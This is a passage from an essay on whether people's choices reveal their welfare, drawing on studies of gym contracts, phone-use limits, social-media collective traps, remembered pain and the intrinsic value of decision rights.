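*Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, by DellaVigna and Malmendier, seems at first to describe a second case of this kind. It uses the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over about three years. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee, usually between $70 and $85, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

A member who knows how often she will go should take the monthly contract only if it makes each visit cheaper:

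monthly fee ÷ expected visits per month ≤ price of a single visit

With passes at $10 a visit, a gym member has to go seven or eight times a month for a monthly contract to save her money. The 866 members who chose the monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer paid an average of $75.26 a month in their first six months and went 4.36 times a month, or about $17 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by buying passes and going just as often. Over a whole membership, the 866 lost an average of $614 out of $1,423 spent.

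But the pass doesn't dominate the monthly contract, because someone who goes ten times a month is better off with the contract. Members who went less often hadn't necessarily made a mistake either, since they might have bought the contract to make themselves go.

The standard model of self-control shows how this could work. A person with present bias gives full weight to today's burdens and benefits but multiplies everything later by a fraction β. Suppose β is 0.7, and a visit to the gym takes 10 units of effort and brings 12 units of better health later. When she signs up, both are in the future, so a visit is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 and she plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full and the visit is worth 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6, so she stays at home. On an easier day, when the effort is only 8, the visit is worth 0.4 if entry is free, but a charge of 1 at the door would lower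 that to −0.6. A member who understood this about herself could reasonably pay a flat fee to make each visit free.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think commitment explains only part of what they found. On average, members let 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, and those without large subsidies paid $187 for this idle time. To leave, they only had to send a note or cancel in person. Someone who knows she procrastinates realises she will be no keener to cancel tomorrow, so she cancels soon. In the researchers' simulations, a member like this with a β of 0.8 delays for less than two weeks on average. A member who wrongly expects to have more willpower tomorrow can put off cancelling day after day. With a β of 0.7, such a member takes more than 60 days, as real members did.

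Members with monthly contracts had paid extra for the freedom to leave, yet they were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had signed up for a full year. Annual contracts expired unless members renewed them.

At a shopping mall, the researchers also asked gym users how often they expected to go the following month. The average answer was 9.50 visits, while comparable members in the records averaged 4.17. The survey was small, and its respondents weren't the members in the records. Still, the gap fits the view that members overestimated their future willpower, or perhaps how efficiently they would get chores done.

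Sales pressure might explain some of the gym contracts, as DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge, but ignorance of the alternatives probably doesn't. One health insurer told its customers that they could either pay $6 a visit or get a discount on the flat fee. The 1,566 customers who took a discounted monthly contract paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

So the gym contracts are bad choices mainly by the members' own standards. The members expected to go more often and cancel sooner than they did. This is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from purchases. An economist who saw only the contracts would conclude that members went at least twice a week, and might credit the clubs with health improvements that never happened.

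### Locks that people buy for themselves

Purchase records rarely show what people had planned to do. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) collected data on both plans and behaviour in an experiment on phone use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

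A random group of participants could set daily limits on their use. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases they couldn't override it on the spot. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end of the study. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting feature.

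Someone who trusts herself to put the phone down has no reason to pay for a lock on it. A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation for limits that participants kept for 12 weeks than for a single tick on a form. However, the surveys guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this help.

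Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps now therefore seems to make people want to use them more later. Participants predicted this effect correctly when asked, yet they barely acted on it. People who took it into account would have started cutting down as soon as they heard about the coming payments, but participants did so only 12 per cent as much as the researchers' model implied such people would.

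Habit magnifies the effect of a small weakness of will, because spending too long on an app today leads to more use next week. Using a model that combines habit and self-control problems, the researchers estimated that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a fall of 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as the rate at which habits fade. The effect also varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that lack of self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

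All these estimates count a minute as excessive if the person wouldn't have chosen it in advance. A sceptic could ask why the plan she made on Sunday should overrule what she does on Tuesday night. She may have been priggish on Sunday and forgotten how much she enjoys watching videos after work. The lock shows only that her two choices conflict, not which one should prevail.

People who overuse a product are also not necessarily worse off for having it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from weak self-control at about $4.62 a person over three weeks. They note that people can still benefit greatly from a product they overuse, and cite estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American consumers. Those estimates are based on how much people would want to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps it.

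### Wishing that the product didn't exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024) that valuing social media by how much money people would demand to quit leaves out an important harm to those who don't use it. If everyone on campus uses TikTok, a student who deletes it may miss jokes, gossip and invitations. She might therefore demand a lot of money to quit, even if she would be happier if nobody had joined.

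They tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. First, each student named the smallest payment for which she would deactivate her account for four weeks while other people kept using theirs. To give her a reason to answer honestly, the researchers would draw an offer at random and pay her that amount to deactivate only if it was at least as high as her figure. If she needed $50 to make up for staying off TikTok but claimed $80, she would not get an offer of $60 and would miss a gain of $10. If she claimed $30, she might have to give up TikTok for $40.

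Users wanted to be paid an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. The researchers then asked about a collective deactivation, in which all participating students at the user's university, including the user, would leave the platform for four weeks. TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid something.

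The two questions compare the student's present situation with different alternatives. Write u(she uses, others use) for how well off she is now. Then:

value of access = u(she uses, others use) − u(she doesn't, others use)

value of existence = u(she uses, others use) − u(she doesn't, nobody does)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves u(she doesn't, others use) − u(she doesn't, nobody does), the effect of everyone else's use on a non-user. For TikTok, the averages give −24 − 55 = −79, so a student without an account would be about $79 worse off over four weeks on a campus full of TikTok users than on one with none. For Instagram, the figure is −6 − 47 = −53.

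These numbers are rough. The researchers promised to carry out the collective deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram. Only around half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would rather live in a world without the platform. Instagram was the less popular of the two on this simpler question, but TikTok was less popular in the payments. People may want a month's break on one campus without wanting to abolish the product.

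The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students would pay to switch off anything on a phone. Students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 per cent wanted a world without them. A general dislike of phones or technology companies therefore probably doesn't explain why students would pay to be rid of TikTok. Some students may still have wanted TikTok gone for their friends' sake, in which case their payments don't measure their own well-being.

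Bursztyn and colleagues emphasise that people who are fully rational and have perfect self-control can still fall into such traps. A student who uses TikTok because everyone else does is choosing the better of her two options. She would most like a state in which nobody uses it, but that isn't one of the options. When the researchers offered students something close to it, many chose it.

So the experiment isn't a counterexample to the choice-based account, because a campus without TikTok is a different state of the world from one in which she alone is off TikTok. But it is a serious problem for the common argument that a popular product must make its users better off, because otherwise they wouldn't use it.

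### How people feel afterwards

Steven Levitt studied larger decisions in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He set up a website where people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it more than 20,000 times. One side of the coin meant making the change and the other meant staying as they were. Levitt later asked them what they had done and how they felt.

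Participants did not have to follow the coin toss, but they were more likely to make a change if it came up heads, which meant change. Among those with important decisions, the people who got heads were happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision. Comparing people who quit a job with people who stayed would not have shown this, because those who quit may have had worse jobs, more savings or more cheerful temperaments. The toss was random, so the heads and tails groups should have been alike at the start.

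If undecided people judged their prospects correctly, a push in either direction should have made little difference to how they felt on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about changing their lives. His evidence covers only undecided people who were willing to consult a coin. Many of them never answered the later surveys, which would bias the result if people who were pleased with a change they had made were more likely to reply. The finding also bears on well-being only to the extent that well-being depends on happiness.

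In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which economists infer from purchases and gambles. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by utility. If people always chose what would feel best, the two measures would give the same ranking of outcomes.

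Kahneman and his co-authors treat the total experienced utility of an episode as the sum of how it feels at each moment. They contrast this with remembered utility, which is how the person rates the episode afterwards. People have to choose based on what they remember, and their memory of an episode doesn't reflect the sum of its moments very well.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Kahneman and three colleagues reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). Thirty-two men held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which is still painful but slightly less so. When the men were allowed to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

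Suppose the pain is 8 a second at 14°C and falls steadily to 6 during the extra half-minute. The short trial then contains 60 × 8 = 480 units of pain, and the long one contains 480 + 30 × 7 = 690. But if people remember an episode by averaging its worst moment and its last, as Kahneman and his colleagues proposed, they will remember the short trial as an 8 and the long one as (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7, so they will prefer the trial that contained more pain. The result doesn't depend on these invented numbers, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus the pain of the extra half-minute.

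This is close to the insurance case, with pain in place of money, but it still assumes that the men wanted less pain. One of them could say, even after being told about the extra 30 seconds of mild discomfort, that a gentler ending was worth it to him, and he would be hard to fault. More likely, most of them chose the long trial because they remembered it as the milder one, which would make their choice a mistake of belief.

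In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and three colleagues published in 2020, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of subjective well-being. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Afterwards, they also put a lower price on having Facebook.

Allcott and a larger team reported two further experiments in 2025. Participants left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while the control groups left for only the first week. By their summary, the five extra weeks improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. In the experiment with phone limits and payments, the payments raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression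 and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero.

These gains are small, and participants necessarily knew they had left Facebook, so some may have reported how they thought a month offline should feel. Still, it is surprising that people demand money to give up these platforms and then feel, if anything, slightly better without them.

The Facebook studies also complicate the collective-trap explanation, because participants left while nearly everyone they knew stayed. If being left out were as painful as the students' answers imply, participants' mood should have worsened. Facebook's adult users may have less to miss than students on TikTok, or people may overestimate how bad missing out will feel. Bursztyn and colleagues allow for the second possibility, saying that the loss to non-users could reflect either real exclusion or a misperception of it. To the extent that it is a misperception,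 some of the students in the trap are making a mistake after all.

### What people choose for besides happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested whether people choose what they think would give them greater well-being. They presented 2,699 people with hypothetical pairs of options and asked which option they would choose and which would give them greater well-being, for example by making them happier or more satisfied with life. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year with reasonable hours and seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep.

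In the survey, the option people said they would choose was also the one they expected to be better for their well-being 83 per cent of the time. This agreement is strong but imperfect, since unrelated answers to two-option questions would match about half the time. The differences usually followed a pattern. Beyond expected well-being as the survey measured it, people's choices also depended on how they expected an option to affect their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

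This is good evidence that people usually aim at their own well-being, but weaker evidence that they achieve it. The same person gave both answers in the same survey, and neither answer reported an actual outcome. A new gym member might say that she would choose the monthly contract and that it would make her happier, but be wrong about how often she would go.

The disagreements matter more for the argument. Someone who takes the job at $140,000, expecting to be more tired and less cheerful, may be doing it to pay for her children's education. If a researcher then compares her mood with that of people who took the other job, her choice will look like an error, even though she expected to feel worse and accepted it. So even on a terminal-value account, low happiness scores alone can't show that a person chose badly, unless happiness is the only thing that makes a life go well.

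The Facebook results are open to the same reply. People might accept a slightly worse mood in return for news or contact with distant relatives. This reply doesn't work for the insurance plans, which offered no such compensation.

### Welfare as whatever people choose

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject this line of criticism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that in standard economics, welfare simply means what people choose. An economist who says that a reform would raise Ann's welfare means that she would choose the situation after the reform over the situation before it. A psychologist who shows that Ann would be more cheerful without the reform hasn't contradicted the economist, because the finding is about her mood.

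They think the critics want economists to act as therapists, who may try to change what patients want or help them want things that will make them happier. In their view, an economist takes people's aims as given and studies how institutions such as markets and taxes work when people pursue those aims, which doesn't require a theory of happiness.

This position can account for more of the evidence than one might expect. The phone users chose to lock their phones, and the students chose to pay for a campus without TikTok. An economist can treat both choices as facts about welfare, in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, without asking anyone how they feel. When a person buys a lock but overuses her phone on days without one, her choices alone don't determine which of them to follow, but the economist can still describe the conflict in terms of choice.

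The insurance choices are harder to reconcile with revealed preference. The employees picked the expensive plan from a menu that included the cheaper one. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, applied to the plans as the firm described them, implies that the employees had higher welfare with less money and the same medical care. An economist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the employees didn't understand their options and would have chosen differently if they had. This is sensible, and Bernheim and Taubinsky treat Norman and his apple the same way. But it replaces what the employees chose with what they would have chosen under better conditions.

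Gul and Pesendorfer may define the word as they like, and their definition usefully keeps economists from presenting their own tastes as findings about other people's good. But it is less accurate as a description of what economists generally mean. Bernheim and Taubinsky say that the standard approach to evaluating policy assumes that people always choose what is best for them. They trace this assumption to three premises: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, a single coherent and stable set of preferences governs her judgements, and she chooses what she judges to be best. These are claims about people, and the studies of insurance and gyms are evidence that they are sometimes false.

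If welfare means whatever people choose, then "people choose what maximises their welfare" is true by definition, and no experiment can refute it. The claim also stops being a reason to leave people's choices alone. Suppose the firm's benefits manager wonders whether to remove the dominated plans from the menu. She knows from the enrolment figures that most employees choose them, but she wants to know whether employees would be better off without those plans. She can't answer that using Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, because it adds nothing to the enrolment figures.

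## When the act of choosing changes how good the outcome is

Even if every employee understood insurance perfectly, the benefits manager couldn't tell from enrolment figures whether removing the dominated plans would make them better off, because an employee's well-being can depend on the menu as well as on the plan she picks. One employee might enjoy having a choice of plans, while another might find it stressful.

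Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that for this reason choices alone can never show which situations are better for people, even if economists have unlimited data and nobody makes mistakes. They write h(x|X) for how well off a person is if she takes option x from menu X. If c(X) is the option she actually takes, her well-being when she faces the menu is:

H(X) = h(c(X)|X)

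Policies usually change people's menus, so a policymaker needs to know H(X). Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person is perfectly rational, meaning that she always chooses the option with the highest h on her menu. She has true beliefs, judges well and aims at her own good, so she meets all of Hersch's conditions.

Economists usually also assume menu independence, meaning that an option is equally good for her whatever else she could have had. With both assumptions, her choices do rank menus. If she takes candy when she could have an apple, then a menu with only candy is better for her than a menu with only an apple, and adding candy to the menu can't hurt her. Afriat's method also relies on menu independence, because it gives each bundle a single score that doesn't change with the menu.

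### Cake, death and candy

Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example is a person who always takes cake over a painful early death, but who would be best off if death were her only option:

h(death | {death}) > h(cake | {cake, death}) > h(death | {cake, death})

When she can choose between cake and death, cake is better for her, so she eats cake. She would value having no way to avoid death, but if an economist offers to take the cake away, she refuses, because the offer itself lets her avoid death by refusing it.

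Nobody believes that such a person exists, but we rule her out by common sense about death and cake, not by observing her choices.

A more believable case is someone who would be better off without a temptation that she will never remove. Suppose an apple is worth 8 to her when there is no candy in the house. When there is candy, eating it is worth 6 and eating the apple is worth only 4, because resisting is unpleasant. She would throw the candy out if doing so didn't bother her. Gul and Pesendorfer published a model in 2001 of people who restrict their own menus like this. But suppose throwing it out makes her feel weak-willed, so the apple is then worth only 5. She keeps the candy and eats it, for 6, although she would have had 8 if her flatmate had never bought any.

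An observer can't distinguish her from someone who likes candy better than apples and feels no temptation. The smoker may be in the same position. She might be better off if the kiosk stopped selling cigarettes, but be too proud to ask the owner.

### Why choices can't rank menus

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, set out the general argument as a short proof. Write U(X, x) for a person's well-being when she takes x from menu X, which is Kőszegi and Rabin's h in different notation. Suppose that U explains all her choices. If x* is what she takes from X, this means that for every option x on that menu:

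U(X, x*) ≥ U(X, x)

Now let W be any rule that gives each menu a number, and define a new utility function:

Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

All the options on a menu share the same W(X), so adding it to both sides of the inequality changes nothing:

U(X, x*) + W(X) ≥ U(X, x) + W(X)

So Ũ explains exactly the same choices as U, on every menu. But the two functions can disagree about which of two menus is better for her. If she takes a* from menu A and b* from menu B, then:

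Ũ(A, a*) − Ũ(B, b*) = U(A, a*) − U(B, b*) + W(A) − W(B)

Since W can be any rule, W(A) − W(B) can be any number, and so can the whole difference. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether A or B is better for her. An economist can make any menu the best of all by making W large enough for that menu.

W stands for the effect a menu has on her regardless of what she chooses from it, such as the pleasure of having options or the strain of deciding. Menu independence assumes there are no such effects. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often reasonable and that economists shouldn't worry about it without a specific reason. The benefits manager can probably safely assume that few employees would long for a dominated plan. Menu independence is a much less safe assumption when people are deciding how to treat each other.

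### Norma and her friend

Suppose Norma has to divide $10 between herself and a friend. The case comes from Kőszegi and Rabin, and Bernheim and his co-authors gave her the name. She is selfish and would love to have all the money, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Her well-being might look like this:

| What happens | Norma's well-being |
| --- | --- |
| She takes everything | 2 |
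| She splits the money equally | 5 |
| Someone else gives her everything, unasked | 10 |
| She asks someone else to give her everything | 2 |

If the decision is hers, she splits the money, because splitting it is worth 5 to her and choosing to keep it all is worth only 2. If she can pass the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything, she still splits it, because passing it on would make her just as responsible. She would gain 5 if someone took the decision away from her and gave her everything, but an economist who relied on her choices would conclude that losing the opportunity to share would make her worse off.

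Her friend Nora feels the same way except that she resents other people making decisions for her, so getting everything unasked is worth only 3 to her. Her utility function is Norma's with a W of −7 on the menu whose only option is "everything for me". Nora makes the same choices as Norma in every situation, yet she would lose 2 if someone else decided for her and gave her everything.

A simplified version of a formula in Kőszegi and Rabin's article produces all of Norma's numbers. Give an equal split a fairness score of 1 and "everything for Norma" a score of 0. Her well-being is then:

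dollars she keeps − 8 × (fairness of the fairest division open to her − fairness of the actual division)

Taking everything gives her 10 − 8 × (1 − 0) = 2, and so does asking for everything, because she could have split the money instead. Splitting gives her 5 − 8 × (1 − 1) = 5. When someone else decides, she has no fairer division available, so she gets 10 − 8 × (0 − 0) = 10. The penalty for unfairness determines what she does, but because she always avoids the penalty, how well off she ends up depends only on the money.

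Norma's case is a serious problem for the choice-based account of desirability. She cares how she came by the money, so a complete description of a world-state has to include that. The state in which she has everything without having asked for it can't be one of her options, because choosing it would turn it into a different state. Ann couldn't choose between the coast and the mountains because Bob was driving, but she could have chosen if she had kept the car. Norma's case is worse for the account, because it makes no sense even to ask what she would choose if she could choose to get everything without choosing it.

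Kőszegi and Rabin describe other cases that are less clear-cut but probably more common. In experiments, most people would rather have $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. They may not mind getting less than the stranger, or they may mind a lot but feel even worse about hurting the stranger. In surveys, people say they are less satisfied with a settlement that gives the other side more, even if their own share is the same. Curiosity can work similarly. Someone might be happier if she were unable to find out when and how she will die, but look up the answer if she could.

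### Choosing what to choose from

Economists have tried to get around this problem by letting people choose which set of options they will face. If someone is indifferent between $2 for certain and a decision that will earn her $3, economists infer that having to make the decision costs her $1. This inference works only if she has no feelings about avoiding the decision, so it doesn't work for Norma.

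Suppose a participant chooses between two menus, one containing only an equal split and the other only "everything for me", and she picks the equal split. She may value the split at 5 and having everything at 2, and have no feelings about the choice itself. Or she may value the split at 5 and having everything at 10, but feel guilt worth −8 if she picks the selfish menu when a fair one is available. Either way, she compares 5 with 2. But if a government imposed one of the divisions on her, she would be better off with the split in the first case and with everything in the second.

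An experimenter could add another stage, in which the person chooses between pairs of menus, but she might then feel guilty about that choice instead. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding stages never solves this problem. Their model adds up the value of the item a person receives and her feelings about the choice at each stage. However many stages the experimenter observes, any values for the items fit the choices equally well if her feelings about choosing make up the difference. The values become measurable if the experimenter assumes that the person has no feelings about the choice at the earliest stage, but no choice in the experiment can test this assumption. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological reason to make it, since choosing a restaurant can be stressful if choosing a dish can.

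### Comparing people on different menus

Since choices can't settle the matter, Kőszegi and Rabin recommend also measuring happiness. They would compare whole groups of people who face different menus, rather than people who made different choices from the same menu. Smokers may be less happy than non-smokers because unhappy people take up smoking. To judge a ban, researchers should compare the average well-being of a group who are free to smoke with that of a similar group who aren't. If a proportion p of the free group smokes, the comparison is between:

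p × h(smoke | {smoke, don't}) + (1 − p) × h(don't | {smoke, don't})

and

h(don't | {don't})

Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan did something close to this with cigarette taxes. Kőszegi and Rabin report the pair's finding that people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke were happier in places with higher taxes. The smokers might have been making a mistake, or they might have been rational people who, like the candy eater, would never restrict themselves. We can decide whether a higher tax would make people happier without knowing which.

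This approach needs a good measure of well-being, and Bernheim and colleagues doubt that a question about happiness provides one. Suppose a man scores 3 for how well fed he feels and 6 for how rested he feels, and nothing else matters to him. If he rates his happiness at 4, he has given food twice the weight of rest, because (2 × 3 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4. If he rates his satisfaction at 5, he has given rest twice the weight of food. He may have used different weights only because he associates "happiness", but not "satisfaction", with a full stomach, in which case the researcher's choice of word determines which life counts as better.

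### Weighing feelings by choices

Bernheim and colleagues propose combining the two methods. They ask people how each option makes them feel and use choices to estimate how much each feeling matters. They can then apply those weights to the feelings people report when someone else decides for them.

In 2021, researchers ran an experiment with 2,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the dictator games, a participant divided money with a stranger by choosing between two options, such as $2 each or $4 for herself and nothing for the stranger. In the computer choices, a computer imposed one of these divisions, and the stranger learned that the participant wasn't responsible. In the opt-out games, the participant could either play a dictator game or take a payment of $3 to $5. If she took the payment, the stranger never heard about the game.

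Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5, both for what they had chosen and for what they had turned down. They were asked to include how they expected to feel later. The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained the choices in the dictator games. If v is the weighted sum of the ratings for an option, the model is:

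P(more equal option) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(v(less equal) − v(more equal)))

The probability of choosing the more equal option is one half when the two sums are equal and about 73 per cent when that option's sum is higher by 1. The researchers converted v into dollars using the computer's allocations that gave the stranger nothing, so getting $4 from the computer while the stranger gets nothing is worth $4 by definition.

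Participants were better off, on average, when the computer made the decision. A less equal division was worth $1.03 less to them when they chose it themselves than when the computer imposed it, and a more equal division was worth $0.37 less. Guilt is an obvious explanation for the larger gap. The smaller one is more surprising, since we might expect people to take pride in sharing. Part of the reason seems to be that participants in the dictator games knew what they were giving up. When participants also saw a description of the division the computer had rejected, the gap shrank to $0.17 for more equal divisions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only to $0.76 for less equal ones.

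A planner who used participants' choices to decide which division to impose would overestimate the advantage of the more equal one by an average of $0.80, a large error in games where nobody could win more than $4. But the average participant was not like Norma. In the game where participants could either split $4 equally or take it all, taking the $4 was worth only $2.31 to them, while splitting it was worth $4.34, slightly more than the $4 it was worth to get the larger sum from the computer.

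In the opt-out games, participants felt guilty about opting out, and having the option made sharing less rewarding for those who stayed. An economist using the older method would have valued the same dictator game at $4.11 based on the opt-out choices, whereas Bernheim and colleagues valued it at $5.01. In a game where the more equal option gave the stranger only $1.50, the two methods agreed to within a few cents, presumably because the two effects cancelled out.

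### What the ratings can support

All these dollar figures depend on self-reports. Consistent exaggeration doesn't change them, because if everyone reports twice as much guilt as they feel, the estimated weight on guilt will be half as large. But the figures would be wrong if people reported guilt differently when a computer decides. The researchers checked that the weights were much the same in the dictator and opt-out games, except that financial satisfaction had a larger weight in the opt-out game. They also found that it made no difference whether they asked for ratings before or after the choice.

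But participants choose nothing when a computer decides, so no choice can confirm that the weights apply there. The method assumes that the same reported feelings are equally good on every menu, rather than that the same option is. This is easier to believe, because it allows for guilt and pride, but choices alone can't test this assumption about well-being. Bernheim and colleagues also assume that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind, which they acknowledge is contentious.

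The ratings do let us test whether happiness or satisfaction alone captures everything that mattered to participants. If either did, the other ratings wouldn't help predict their choices. But with happiness and satisfaction held constant, people were still more likely to choose an option that gave them more financial satisfaction, and less likely to choose one that made them feel guilty or unfair. Correcting for errors in the ratings barely changed this result. Compared with their choices, participants' happiness and satisfaction ratings seem to give more weight to pride and money and less to guilt and unfairness. Measures based on either rating alone substantially underestimated how good it was for participants to choose the more equal division.

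A hedonist could object that this test uses people's choices as the standard for weighing their feelings. If Norma gives guilt more weight when she chooses than it deserves in her life as a whole, her happiness rating might be the better guide. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that people weigh feelings differently when they rate their happiness than when they choose.

### Penalties, reminders and doorbells

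Few people would change how they live over $4, so in March 2025 the researchers ran three surveys, of about 500 people each, on larger decisions. Most respondents thought they would do better if they spent more time planning their finances, health or careers. When asked why they didn't, between 45 and 49 per cent of these people mentioned stress, feeling overwhelmed or a dislike of complexity. A financial adviser might make them a better plan than they would choose for themselves, and spare them the stress.

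Other answers showed the opposite. Americans who withdraw retirement savings early usually pay a 10 per cent penalty, and the researchers asked about raising it to 30 per cent to help people control themselves. Forty-four per cent said the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it, but only 19.3 per cent said it would if the government imposed it. Respondents expected to be much angrier and more irritated if the government imposed it. They also preferred to sign up for reminders rather than have the government make them compulsory.

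These answers are about imagined situations, and some respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of government. Still, they are a reason not to infer too much from the locks people set on their own phones. Someone who would pay $4.20 to be able to limit her screen time might be furious if a ministry imposed the same limit.

In the third survey, respondents imagined either seeing on a doorbell camera that a charity collector for a children's hospital had come by while they were out, or being at home and deciding not to open the door. The hospital gets nothing in either case, but respondents expected to feel guiltier if they had ignored the bell. So the amount someone would pay to avoid the collector is a poor measure of what she would gain from a ban on collecting, which would let her avoid him without feeling responsible.

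### Choosing for its own sake

The retirement answers suggest that having chosen something can be good in itself, as the objector on LessWrong granted. If so, someone has to find out how much value the choosing adds.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method for measuring how much people value the right to decide, apart from what it helps them get. They report that a large majority of their participants valued this right for its own sake.

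Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much money people would give up to make their earnings depend on their own performance. Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, given their own estimates of the chances. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

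Overconfidence would also lead people to bet on themselves, so the experiment described in the working-paper version of *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) had to separate it from a taste for control. Participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right, without knowing that they would later have to choose between bets. When they did choose, they saw only their own estimates. Suppose a participant gave herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 70 per cent, with a prize of $20. A bet on herself is worth $12 on average and a bet on her partner $14, so by her own estimates she gives up an average of $2 for control if she bets on herself.

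Giving participants more information about their partner's ability and the difficulty of the questions did little to reduce the premium, which suggests that they didn't back themselves mainly because they knew less about their partner. The most common premium was zero, but more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid control.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan designed to separate the motives for wanting control. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake. The only significant motive was a wish to rely on themselves, not a wish for power or independence from others.

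These findings differ from those of the dictator games, where people were better off if a computer decided, perhaps because dividing money with a stranger gives people something to feel guilty about and answering a quiz question doesn't. Choosing may well be good for people in some situations and bad for them in others.

Bernheim and colleagues have a deeper objection to the estimates. These experiments measure the value of control by letting people choose whether to have it. But someone who chooses to give up control has still exercised it. A participant who bets on her partner, for example, decided whom to bet on. The experiments therefore don't compare having control with having none.

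The participant who pays $2 to bet on herself might enjoy relying on herself and value that enjoyment at $2. Another participant might get no pleasure from it but would feel $2 worth of shame if she chose to depend on someone else. Both place the same bets and appear to have a control premium of $2. If the experimenter assigned everyone to bet on their partners, the first would lose something she values, while the second would have no choice to be ashamed of and would be $2 better off.

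## Choice under better conditions as the standard

An economist might say that the employees with overpriced insurance would have chosen differently if they had understood it. This view still treats choice as the standard, but it no longer counts every choice. Economists who hold it usually start from the choices people make and exclude some of them. Philosophers more often ask what a person would want if she knew much more than she does.

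### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a ranking based only on the comparisons where a person's choices are consistent. Option x ranks above option y if she never picks y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the choice is framed. They call this the unambiguous choice relation and write it x P* y.

Suppose an employee can choose how much of her pay to save in a pension plan, and the default rate may be 3, 6 or 50 per cent. She tends to stay at the default unless it is 50 per cent, which wouldn't leave her enough for rent.

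| Rates on offer | Default | She saves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 or 50 | either | 3 |
| 6 or 50 | either | 6 |
| 3, 6 or 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 6 or 50 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 6 or 50 | 50 | 3 |

She never saves 50 per cent when she could save 3 or 6, so both rank above 50. The relation doesn't rank 3 against 6, because she picks each over the other under some default. By this standard, an employer makes her better off by moving her from 50 per cent to 3, but we can't tell whether moving her from 3 to 6 helps or harms her.

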